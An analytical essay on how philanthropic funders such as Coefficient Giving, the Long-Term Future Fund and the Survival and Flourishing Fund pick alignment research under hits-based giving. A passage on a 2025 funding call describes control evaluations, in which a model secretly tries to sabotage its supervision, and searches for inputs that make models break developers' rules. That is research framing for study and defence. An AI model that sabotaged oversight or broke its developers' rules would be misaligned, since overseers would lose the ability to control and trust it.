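# Hits-based funding and early signals of promising alignment research

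## How hits-based funding works and who pays for alignment research

In hits-based giving, a philanthropic funder backs many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few very large successes, called hits, to outweigh the failures. Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, described this approach for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he co-founded, and said it was open to funding work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the possible gain was large enough. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work, and several smaller funders fund work in a similar way. This works only if funders can recognise promising work before its results are known. Karnofsky thought hits were rare by nature and probably hard to predict.

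Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what their builders and users intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people checking them. Some study the inner workings of trained models. Others look for training methods that do not reward deception, build tests for dangerous behaviour, or work on the mathematics of idealised agents.

The results of alignment research are hard to judge for years. A funder working on lead poisoning can track lead levels in a population, but for aims such as lowering the probability of a global catastrophe, Coefficient Giving (2025) finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants less useful and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. Alignment is an especially hard case because the outcome that matters most is a disaster that does not happen, and nobody can observe how likely it would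 have been. Much of the work also concerns systems that do not exist yet, so a method that works on today's models may fail on later ones. Research also depends on other people to have an effect, such as teams who build on a paper or graduates of a training programme who go on to do good work. Even then, an evaluator has to guess at counterfactual impact, the difference a grant made compared with what would have happened without it.

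### Expected value and the 2016 arguments

The expected value of a grant is found by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. Karnofsky compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The first has an expected value of 1 × 500 = 500 deaths prevented, and the second has an expected value of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. A funder who cares only about expected value therefore has no built-in preference for safe or risky grants. Karnofsky offered three arguments for expecting risky grants to be the better choice more often.

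Karnofsky's historical argument rests on a few famous grants. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farm productivity in poor countries, which many people regard as the start of the Green Revolution and some credit with saving over a billion people from starvation. According to Jonathan Eig, Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. American conservatives put large sums into long-term legal projects with no way of predicting success, and the political scientist Steve Teles argues that they changed how the legal profession works. A portfolio with one such grant and a great many failures would still have done very well. The argument depends on these grants having caused the effects credited to them, and Karnofsky qualified the accounts with "if accurate". It also leaves out how many comparable grants came to nothing, so it doesn't give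 the base rate of hits. Karnofsky chose the examples for the size of their effects, regardless of whether those effects were good.

Karnofsky also argued that philanthropists have a comparative advantage in funding ideas that are too early, too slow or too hard to explain for governments or investors. Both have more money, but governments have to justify their spending to a wide audience and investors have to make a profit. This argument assumes that freedom from outside pressure improves decisions, but it could just as easily protect bad ones. Coefficient Giving, itself a philanthropic funder, wrote in 2025 that philanthropy has no mechanism that moves money towards the funders who use it best, whereas a company that never turns a profit eventually closes and an investor who chooses well ends up with more capital to invest.

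Another analogy for hits-based funding is venture capital, where most start-ups in a portfolio return little and a few pay for the rest. The analogy holds only if the good done by grants is as unevenly distributed as start-up profits. Investors also find out how much they made once a start-up is sold, goes public or shuts down, whereas philanthropists have no comparable single measure of their results. And an investor can lose only the money invested, while a grant can do harm. Karnofsky therefore wanted grantmakers to consider a project's worst plausible outcome as well as its best.

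### Why tolerating failure makes selection harder

Under this arithmetic, risk does not make a grant better. Karnofsky's long shot matches the certain grant because its chance of success is 10%. If the true chance is 2%, the same million dollars prevents 100 deaths in expectation instead of 500. A funder who can find similar grants with a 15% chance of success prevents 750.

Good and bad pickers look much alike for a long time, even to themselves. Suppose one funder chooses grants with a 10% chance of a hit, another chooses grants with a 2% chance, and each makes twenty. Both will see mostly failures. Each has about a 27% chance of getting exactly one hit, so that record doesn't help tell them apart. Twenty straight misses would be stronger evidence, because the worse funder has a 67% chance of such a run, but the better funder still has a 12% chance. These figures also assume that grants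 succeed or fail independently and that everyone can see at once which ones were hits, and neither assumption is safe in alignment. A funder who tolerates failure therefore gives up the ordinary warning sign of poor judgement, and has to do most of the quality control when choosing the grants.

Funders who back only what already looks impressive can miss projects that later become important. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that many of the organisation's most important grantees "didn't start off looking that way at all". One of his examples is MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers. It got its first $250,000 in 2019 as a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time, and by its own account more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.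 But Berger chose this example after it had succeeded, so it doesn't show how many equally modest student projects from 2019 failed, or how a grantmaker could have told them apart.

### Who decides, and how much they give

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple still supply most of its money. It has spent over $8 billion since 2014 on more than a dozen causes, including AI safety. Specialist staff usually find grants through their own research and recommend them to senior decision-makers. In 2016 Karnofsky and Tuna both had to approve every grant, but they hoped to eventually leave most decisions to the staff member who knew the subject best. In 2025 the technical AI safety team, whose budget covers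 alignment research, published a detailed request for proposals and changed its approval process to move faster. The team gave $46 million in 2024 and more than three times that in 2025.

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-minded giving, and made small grants to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. It relied largely on part-time managers whose main work was research, policy or running organisations. In 2026 they decided to close it. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, written by one of the managers, explains that other funders had moved into the same area, the managers had better uses for their time, and unusual grants created legal risk for the host charity. A successor with different staff, the Transformative AI Fund, gets about a quarter of the remaining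 balance. It has a new name because, in that manager's view, the old fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. If that is right, the record is weak evidence of how well the next grantmakers will choose, unless somebody can put part of that judgement into rules.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects that way, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). For each applicant, the fund's evaluators, called recommenders, each draw a curve showing how valuable the next dollar would be at each level of funding. Tallinn draws similar curves for how far he wants to defer to each recommender. Software then simulates the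 recommenders taking turns to spend, each giving to the applicant that currently ranks highest on their own curves. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

The sums in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* suggest that its twelve recommenders saw the same applicants very differently. The six in the main track put $46,000 towards the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, while the three in a track concerned with freedom put in $1,561,000. Part of that gap may come from the method, since money from one group can lower the value another group places on further funding. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the twelve, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) that he had worked well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application. He thought heavy reliance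 on heuristics was inevitable.

Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is an open platform where applications and grants are public. It practises regranting, in which experts each receive a budget and make grants on their own judgement, sometimes within days.

| Funder | Size of grant | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Under $800,000 on average (technical AI safety) | $157 million on technical AI safety (reported); about $400 million on AI safety as a whole (estimate) | About $1 billion on AI safety (estimate) |
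| Long-Term Future Fund | $5,000 to $200,000 | No published total; recent giving perhaps $3 million a year (estimate) | Closing, with about $3.7 million left to distribute |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Half below about $240,000; largest about $2 million | $34.33 million recommended, all causes (reported) | $20 million to $40 million, all causes (the fund's estimate) |
| Manifund | About $26,000 on average (estimate) | About $6 million (estimate) | About $6 million (estimate) |

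Some of these estimates are shaky. The $400 million is the sum of public grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, so it excludes unpublished grants. The $1 billion is an outside projection and fits poorly with Berger's letter of March 2026, in which he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because some teams would work on creating new organisations that could use more money later. By late July he was saying that Coefficient Giving "might grow a lot", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 figure includes $6 million to $12 million for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, which leaves $14 million to $28 million for its main round. Moskovitz has joined Tallinn in funding its grants this year. Manifund's 2026 figure is double the roughly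 $3 million it moved in the first half of the year.

### The money expected from AI companies

Much larger sums may come next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in autumn 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which KSL valued at $112 billion at the offering price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) estimated that the same pledge was worth $37.8 billion in March, when the company was valued at $380 billion. Transformer is a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Anthropic also matches its employees' equity gifts with its own shares.

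Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the valuations of the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Berger projects about $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) expected the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. These are forecasts of what people intend to give. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the shares may fall before then. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety rather than to other causes that the same donors may support, such as global health and animal welfare.

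Even a small share of this money would strain the existing ways of choosing grants. One per cent of $40 billion is $400 million, roughly the estimated total of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025. Distributing that in grants of $100,000 would require 4,000 decisions a year, whereas Manifund made 234 grants in 2025. Berger already describes grantmakers' time as scarce. But the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement expresses doubt that evaluators' hours are the main bottleneck, and more concern about whether the field can notice important considerations that others have underrated.

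More money will probably change the applicants too. Oliver Habryka, who started the new joint grantmaking platform Lightcone Commons, warned that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation adversarial. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thezvi quotes the warning and agrees that the new giving will go badly by default. A sign of promise that was useful when few people sought grants may stop being useful once applicants learn to display it.

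The new donors may also share blind spots. Many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as the people they might fund, and Transformer suspects that groups campaigning to pause AI development will receive little of their money. If so, more funding could still go to a narrow set of ideas, and funding many risky projects offers little protection when they can all fail for the same reason.

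## What the funders say they look for

An indicator is a trait of a person, proposal or paper that a funder takes as a sign of promise before there are any results. The indicators that alignment funders have published fall into four groups. The first concerns the person, such as their past work, technical skill or honesty. The second concerns the proposal, including the research question, the plan and the argument that success would reduce risk. The third concerns the situation around the project, especially whether the timing is right and whether anyone else would fund it. The fourth is endorsement by people the funder trusts. An endorsement is usually an opinion about the person or the proposal, so it adds information only if the endorser knows more than the grantmaker does.

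### Open Philanthropy's principles in 2016

Karnofsky spent much of his 2016 essay on requirements that Open Philanthropy would not impose. It would fund work that lacked strong evidence, a high chance of success or the agreement of experts, and it would not go to great lengths to avoid controversy. It would also accept grants that staff could not fully justify in writing, that appealed to staff members' friends and hardly anyone else, or that made the organisation look overconfident and underinformed. He tested each requirement by asking whether it fitted the best grants he could imagine, such as the one behind the Green Revolution. He thought hits-based giving should avoid any rule that would systematically discourage successes of that size, however sensible the rule was elsewhere.

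Karnofsky argued that good evidence takes a long and well-funded effort to produce, so a funder who insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored and paid for. One more grant to such an idea is unlikely to be a hit. He was a little more respectful of expert opinion. He wanted staff to know what the experts thought and took it as a bad sign if none of them agreed with a grant, but when experts disagreed with each other, he wanted staff to pick a side.

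None of this helps anyone find a good grant, because a funder who stops requiring evidence opens the door to all the bad ideas that lack it as well as to the next Green Revolution.

Karnofsky's positive principles have more influence on which grants are chosen. He wanted staff to consider how important, neglected and tractable a problem was, to hesitate over projects that suited another funder, and to be wary of ideas that matched conventional wisdom, since such ideas rarely stay short of money for long. He preferred supporting strong leaders with few conditions to funding unremarkable people to carry out a plan the funder liked. He also wanted grants to start from the excitement of trusted people with world-class knowledge of the field.

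In Karnofsky's ideal case, a staff member who knows a cause deeply is very excited about someone whose unusual approach few others appreciate. The idea sounds strange to Karnofsky at first, but the staff member has already thought about all his objections. Much of this describes the grantmaker rather than the applicant. The 2016 principles would be hard to turn into a scoring rule, because an applicant cannot put a programme officer's depth of knowledge on a form and an outsider cannot observe it.

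Relying on trusted people also creates conflicts of interest. Karnofsky had friends and housemates in the effective altruism community, a movement to work out how to do the most good, and belonged to it himself. He decided against barring his friends from advising him or seeking grants, because the few best projects might come from them. Staff had to disclose their connections, look for the strongest counterarguments and consult colleagues without such ties. These precautions guard against one grantmaker's bias, but they do less when everyone the staff consult has the same picture of what alignment research should look like.

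### The rewritten principles

Coefficient Giving has since published a shorter page that draws on Karnofsky's article but gives different advice in several places. The biggest addition is a preference for individuals and teams with strong track records. Coefficient Giving says one of its most consistent findings is that past performance predicts future results. It also tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and legible outputs, meaning results that an outsider can recognise. If staff aren't sure what success would look like, they turn the project down. Grant investigators forecast a project's chances and track those forecasts over time. When they are very unsure, they decide with the help of a minimum expected return, which Coefficient Giving calls its bar for impact.

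The attitude to risk has shifted a little too. In 2016, Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy would fail. Coefficient Giving now expects many of its grants to do about as well as predicted, some to achieve nothing, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. It suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and sees this as a practical reason to sometimes choose the safer grant. It has also dropped the passages on friends, echo chambers and looking overconfident, and the preference for funding strong leaders with few conditions.

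The claim about track records would be very useful to other funders if Coefficient Giving had published the evidence for it, but it gives no figures and doesn't name the fields in which it found the pattern. The claim also fits awkwardly with Berger's remark about important grantees that started out looking modest, such as MATS, which had no record to judge in 2019. Both statements could be true if people with good records reliably do decent work while some of the hits come from people without good records. In that case, favoring applicants with good records would raise the average quality of grants but miss some of the hits.

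None of the three hits that Coefficient Giving describes on the page is an AI safety grant. One is its support since 2017 for David Baker's protein design laboratory at the University of Washington. Baker was already a leader in his field, but he struggled to get steady funding for using machine learning, which was then unproven. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Another is early funding for the American movement to loosen restrictions on building homes, which later won reforms in California and New York City. The last is a set of campaigns against the worst forms of confinement on farms. Over 2,700 companies have now promised to stop using eggs from caged hens.

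All three cases eventually produced a result people could see: a prize, a change in the law, and a list of companies. A funder can use results like these to check which of its indicators were right. The disappointments Coefficient Giving admits to, in malaria research, pandemic policy and basic science, also come from outside AI safety. The page therefore offers little direct evidence that the same principles identify good alignment research.

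### Criteria for alignment research in 2025

Open Philanthropy's most detailed criteria for alignment research are in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). Its technical AI safety team planned to spend about $40 million over five months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first sent a 300-word summary, and the team invited those with promising summaries to send a full proposal. The request listed 21 research areas, with eight marked as favourites and three as areas where the team would have a high bar. New organisations also faced a higher bar. But the team encouraged people to apply even if they had barely thought about the topics before, so it did not require a track record in alignment.

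The team chose the areas partly because it thought AI systems might be able to do most of the work of today's office professionals within a few years, and it wanted safety methods ready for them. It also admitted that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew, and said the list was not an objective ranking of the most important research.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) sets separate criteria for each of the 21 research areas. Many of these criteria concern how the research is designed. One favourite area was control evaluations, which test whether a system for supervising AI would still work if the AI were secretly trying to sabotage it. A proposal needed realistic tasks that gave a malicious model the chance to do harm, a "blue team" to build the safeguards, and a "red team" to design the model's attack. Another favourite was the search for inputs that make a model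 break its developers' rules. The model had to pursue a forbidden goal competently, because Open Philanthropy's team expected clumsy failures to disappear as models improved.

An evaluator can check criteria like these fairly quickly, and an applicant can write a proposal to meet them. These criteria identify work on questions the funder already thinks are important. Two evaluators could agree completely on whether a proposal met the criteria and both be wrong about whether its question mattered.

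Open Philanthropy asked more about the person when a proposal was harder to check. For "moonshots", entirely new approaches to aligning AI systems far more capable than people, applicants needed a strong record of research progress in a difficult field with little feedback. They also had to name the specific dangers they would address and make a strong case that the main problems could be solved. For conceptual work on AI risk, applicants needed a deep knowledge of the existing arguments, or at least a willingness to acquire it, and a record of clear writing on complex subjects. The team set a high bar for both areas and warned that, for moonshots and some of the conceptual work, "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". It encouraged anyone considering another area to choose that instead.

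This admission concerns the kind of work that Karnofsky had described as ideal, an unusual approach that few others appreciate. A high bar helps little when evaluators cannot tell good proposals from bad ones, because it cuts the number of both unless a track record or an adviser's opinion supplies the missing information. The team's planning grants were a better answer. They would pay for three to six months of writing out an idea, talking to advisers and occasionally running a small pilot, so that evaluators had more evidence before they risked a larger sum.

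Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance proposals used the same general criteria for every subject: theory of change (the argument for how the work would lead to the intended result), track record, strategic judgement, risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. These criteria leave far more to the individual evaluator than the technical ones do.

### Looking for founders in 2026

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is a call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations, especially on problems that no one owns. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* describes top talent as the bottleneck, and the selection criteria are mostly about the founder. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the team wants ambitious people who move fast, put impact first and can build excellent teams. Any of several backgrounds counts in an applicant's favour, including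 machine learning research, building security-critical systems, auditing, founding or scaling an organisation, and a good record of spotting talent. Applicants also need a convincing theory of change, but they can ignore the team's list of ideas, because the team expects the very best founders to have strong opinions about what to do. This programme returns to Karnofsky's earlier preference for strong people over appealing plans.

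The list of backgrounds is so broad that many accomplished people would match at least one item. Most of the selection has to happen later, when promising candidates send in their track record, capabilities and plans, and the strongest go directly to a short pitch meeting. Coefficient Giving automatically discards submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI and those its systems flag as written by AI.

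Endorsement also has a formal role in Tailwind. Coefficient Giving is setting up a network of talent scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals of founders. The bounty may bring in people the staff would never have met. It also gives referrers a financial interest, so their recommendations are weaker evidence than the opinion of a researcher with nothing to gain.

Coefficient Giving funds founders in stages. A founder can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, then $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and eventually $20 million to $200 million or more to expand it. If the work goes well, they can apply for the second stage after three months. The funder can therefore pay for some early evidence instead of having to recognise a hit from the application alone. But it is hard to say what that evidence would be. Coefficient Giving's staff point out that even a company's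 revenue may have little to do with its effect on risk. After three months, a founder can show little more than that they have hired good people and done what they promised.

### What the Long-Term Future Fund's managers wrote in 2019

General principles don't show how a grantmaker will apply them to a particular person. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) is unusually open about this and gives the fund managers' reasons for 21 grants worth $875,150. The manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the explanation, so the reasons are mostly those of each grant's strongest supporter.

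Alex Turner, a computer science PhD student, got $30,000 to spend more time on alignment. He had been working on impact measures, mathematical ways to stop an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Oliver Habryka, then one of the managers, thought impact measures very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment, but he recommended the grant partly because he admired how Turner worked. Turner had studied many maths textbooks and reviewed them in public, started on open problems before finishing the background reading, and asked for criticism early. Other researchers whose judgement Habryka trusted were also excited about the work, and he wrote that without their support he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one of that size.

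Alex Zhu, another manager, recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo. All three were trying to clarify basic concepts in AI safety, using ideas from fields as different as theoretical biology and category theory. Zhu gave almost the same reasons each time. He found the research directions promising, he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the applicant, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would assess the results. A MIRI researcher had also recommended Girardo, and Zhu had founded a software company with Srinivasan.

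Learning a lot from someone is a reasonable sign of their ability, but how much a listener learns also depends on how much they knew beforehand, and nobody else can check it. MIRI's assessment would bring in more expertise, but only after the fund had paid, and MIRI alone would judge whether the grants had worked, using its own idea of good research.

In the next round, covered in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), Habryka had firmer evidence for a grant to Joar Skalse, an Oxford undergraduate who wanted $10,000 to improve his machine learning skills. Skalse had already co-written a paper on mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that run their own search, possibly for a goal their developers didn't intend. Habryka was still using the paper's terms months later, which was rare for new terminology in the field, and the paper had cleared up several specific questions for him.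 He had also seen researchers he respected mention it favourably. This is better evidence than a private conversation because anyone can read the paper and disagree with his assessment. It is weakened by the fact that the paper had several authors and Habryka didn't know exactly what Skalse had contributed.

In the same round, Stag Lynn got $23,000 to spend a year building technical skills. He had won a gold medal in the Latvian mathematical olympiad, and Habryka described success in such competitions as "one of the best predictors we have" of future progress on the core issues in AI safety. Zhu, who recommended the grant, added Habryka's comments to his own because he had recently shared a home with Lynn. Medals are public and easy to compare, so a funder could use them directly in a trait-based heuristic, a fixed rule that turns traits into a score or a decision. But Habryka gave no figures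 for how olympiad winners had fared in alignment research.

An applicant's chances could also depend on who else applied. Habryka explained in the Long-Term Future Fund's August write-ups that he could mostly only choose from the applications that arrived. Many of the projects he backed fell well short of what he would have designed, but he recommended them because they passed a moderate bar for quality and were among the few available projects of an important type. In April, for instance, he had supported Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, partly because he knew of nobody else in the field who had put serious effort into video.

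Habryka also considered how much to give the best organisations. He thought highly of MIRI's staff, their integrity and their other backers, but recommended only $50,000 because MIRI already had enough money for its current plans. He was uneasy about this because, if a few organisations do most of the good, funders should probably keep giving to the ones they believe in most. But he wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's April round that this argument works only if funders can tell which organisations those are, and he was very unsure that he could. A retrospective review later followed up the fund's 2018 and 2019 grants.

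### Scores and thresholds

By 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was receiving far more applications, with 878 between March 2022 and March 2023. It funded 263, about 30%. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who both worked on the fund, described the process in the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). One manager took charge of each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the application if the average was above a threshold.

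The threshold changed with the fund's finances. It was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 by August, when donations were low and applications unusually strong. An application with an average of 2.4 would have succeeded in October 2022 but failed that December. The fund's past decisions therefore reflect how much money it had at the time as well as what it saw as promising.

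Managers scored carefully only when an application was close to the threshold. They were mostly judging how likely it was to meet the threshold, and did not try to estimate how much good it would do per dollar. This saved time, but a hits-based funder would also like to know which of its easy acceptances might do a hundred times as much good as the others, and it cannot learn that from the scores.

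Zhang and Parikh blended real applications into made-up examples to show donors what their money would fund. With only $100,000 to spend in six months, the fund might support a highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science who wanted to look for new ways in which advanced models fail. With $7.5 million, it might also fund lower-ranked applicants, such as a computer science PhD who had produced no substantial results from an earlier grant and now wanted to change subject. Good references and past results seem to have raised applicants' rankings, although the examples leave out most of what the fund managers knew about each person. Zhang and Parikh asked applicants not to model their proposals on the higher-ranked examples.

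Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant, a student or recent graduate of a top university who wants to do independent research. Often a mentor is keen on the project but the fund's managers are not. Signs of dedication, exceptional talent or a more substantial track record would improve Zhang's opinion of such an applicant. Evidence of deceit, or of a habit of taking risky steps without consulting anyone, would lower it. Nearly all of these factors concern the person, since the managers had already decided that the proposal was unexciting.

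In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more disguised cases from just above or below its funding threshold. Each included achievements such as papers at major machine learning conferences, advice to government agencies or a volunteer programme that had grown from 20 people to over 150. The fund didn't say which applications it had accepted. If these sketches are representative, an impressive record was common among borderline applicants and wasn't enough on its own to get a grant.

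According to *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a smaller grantmaker, favours people who have already done valuable work but is very open to newcomers to AI safety if there are other signs that they may do great work.

### When other funders have already said no

A project that nobody has funded may be neglected, which Karnofsky counted in its favour, or other funders may have looked at it and found something wrong. Zhang (2023) warned new donors about the second possibility in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*. Adverse selection here means that the projects still looking for money are worse than average, because better-informed funders have already funded the good ones.

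Suppose 100 out of 1,000 applications are good, and a careful funder accepts 70 of those and 90 of the 900 bad ones. Only 30 of the remaining 840 are good, so the share of good projects has dropped from 10% to under 4%. A new donor who doesn't know about the earlier decisions may mistake all 840 for overlooked opportunities. If the first funder had chosen at random, the share would still be about 10%, so the problem is larger when that funder has better judgement.

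Donors often cannot find out why a project failed to get money, and many never ask. As Zhang explained, the reasons may rest on private information, and publishing them could humiliate applicants or put off good ones. A public rejection might also lead other funders to copy a very subjective judgement.

Zhang gave disguised examples, mostly from the Long-Term Future Fund. One academic presented a line of research as new, but a scientist from a neighbouring field said it was common there. Another application had several endorsements from the community, but after reading it carefully, the managers could not see how it differed from ordinary work on making AI more capable. Perhaps the most common reason on the list was that applicants had produced mediocre results with an earlier grant. In some cases Zhang found credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Several donors had backed projects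 because they were sure the fund would approve them, when it had already rejected some.

Most of these problems would not show up in an application. The applications had novelty, good references and confident plans, and the managers found the problems by asking someone else or checking what had happened to an earlier grant. But the examples come from a funder explaining its own rejections, and it chose them partly because they were interesting. Zhang included one counterexample, an applicant whose history had worried him in a few ways. Another funder paid for the project without the same checks, and as far as he could tell, none of his worries came true.

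A reply from Manifund questioned how much all this matters, although Manifund has since drawn its own markers of a good grant from reviews of its early grants. The reply gave an example of 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing. Funding all of them produces 1,000 − 400 = 600 units. Screening out the four harmful projects would add 400 units, but screening isn't worthwhile if it has more than a 40% chance of also removing the hit. The reply then changed the numbers to two projects that do 1,000 units of good each and three that do 1,000 units of harm each. Funding everything now produces 2,000 − 3,000 = −1,000 units, so rejecting every project would be better.

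The disagreement is about how bad the worst alignment grants can be, and whether hits look suspicious at the start. The author suspected that the best projects often don't look very good early on, and that they do much more good than the worst projects do harm. Zhang worried more about many funders deciding separately, because a harmful project can then get funded if just one of them misjudges it. He accepted that a few closely coordinated funders may all make the same mistake, and he wasn't sure how to balance the two risks.

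### The funders side by side

| Funder | Person | Proposal | Situation | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2016 | Strong leadership, unusual perspective | Very large best case, acceptable worst case | Important, neglected, tractable; poor fit for other funders | Excitement of trusted, well-informed people |
| Coefficient Giving, rewritten principles | Strong track record | Clear goals, legible outputs | Important, neglected, tractable | Close relationships with the best-informed people in a field |
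| Open Philanthropy, 2025 technical call | Research record for moonshots, clear writing for conceptual work | Detailed criteria for each research area | Methods needed within a few years | No general criterion |
| Coefficient Giving, Project Tailwind | Ambition, speed, team-building, relevant experience | Convincing theory of change | Problems that no one owns | Talent scouts, paid referrals |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2019 | Independent thinking, useful past work, olympiad results | Promising direction, sometimes despite a manager's doubts | One of few projects of its type | Trusted researchers, often at MIRI |
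| Long-Term Future Fund, 2023 | Dedication, talent, track record, honesty | Whether managers find the project compelling | Threshold depends on money available | Mentors and advisers |

All of these funders look at the person, but they differ on what counts as a good record. For Skalse it was one paper, for Lynn it was a set of medals, and for a Tailwind founder it might be a company. A scoring rule would need to weight medals against papers, which none of these funders has tried to do.

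Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the funders were never fully independent. Asya Bergal was chairing the Long-Term Future Fund while working at Open Philanthropy, according to the staff list in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023). Open Philanthropy had historically supplied about 40% of the fund's money, and in 2021 and 2022 the fund tried to some degree to match Open Philanthropy's standard for grants. Funders that share staff, money and standards will tend to name the same indicators, whether or not those indicators predict anything.

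### Missing reasons and unknown weights

Published reasons may not be the ones that decided a grant. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's staff recommended grants in internal documents, and other employees rewrote these for the public after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. Karnofsky wanted it that way so that nobody would avoid a good grant because it was hard to explain. In 2019 Habryka instead tried to write down what had actually persuaded him, even where he could have given a more defensible argument. His write-ups are probably closer to the real reasons, but they leave out whatever he could not say publicly about a named person.

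The funders also don't say how much each indicator counted. Habryka came close when he wrote that the endorsements had been necessary in Turner's case. In the same Long-Term Future Fund round, he praised the research of Tegan McCaslin, who studied the future of AI, but added that his brief look at it was not why he had recommended her, as a reader would otherwise have assumed. Managers also weighed the same evidence differently. Zhang recalled that when none of them found a project convincing on the merits, some gave more weight than others to the applicant's good endorsements or useful past work. Another manager said in the same discussion that one person evaluated the vast majority of grants and the chair then checked the decision. An applicant's chances may therefore have depended on which manager evaluated the application.

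The 2019 write-ups also cover only the applications that managers recommended. If every successful applicant had a respected supporter, we learn little from that unless we know how many rejected applicants had one too. To find out which indicators work, a funder would have to record them for everyone who applies and later compare them with the results. Zhang thought in 2023 that grantmakers should carefully evaluate past grants, but said they weren't competent enough to do it.

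## Open Philanthropy grants traced from written reasons to results

Open Philanthropy published unusually detailed reasons for some of its early AI grants, and several of those grants are now old enough to compare the reasons with the results. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, Karnofsky said he expected philanthropy's impact to take five to twenty years to show. Until then, he said, he would be happy if more people were doing AI safety research, especially with Open Philanthropy's money.

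The cases below are Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI, its partnership with OpenAI, and its fellowships for doctoral students. They aren't a random sample. Open Philanthropy wrote at length about MIRI because many people found its work hard to assess, and about OpenAI because the grant was large and unusual.

### How reviewers rated MIRI's papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for it to hire four to six more full-time researchers. But Open Philanthropy's staff could not tell how good MIRI's research was. MIRI worked outside mainstream academia. Its Agent Foundations programme was a mathematical study of how a highly reliable AI system would reason. The work did not fit neatly into any academic field, and few people clearly had the background to judge it.

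Open Philanthropy therefore asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers, the AI researchers Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, divided up the four written papers, with two advisers reading each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and advisers then spent a whole day discussing it together.

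One paper impressed its outside reviewer, who thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work, and another got very mixed reviews. Overall, the reviewers found the research "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers thought the five results together were roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also doubted that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation as much as the industrial revolution did.

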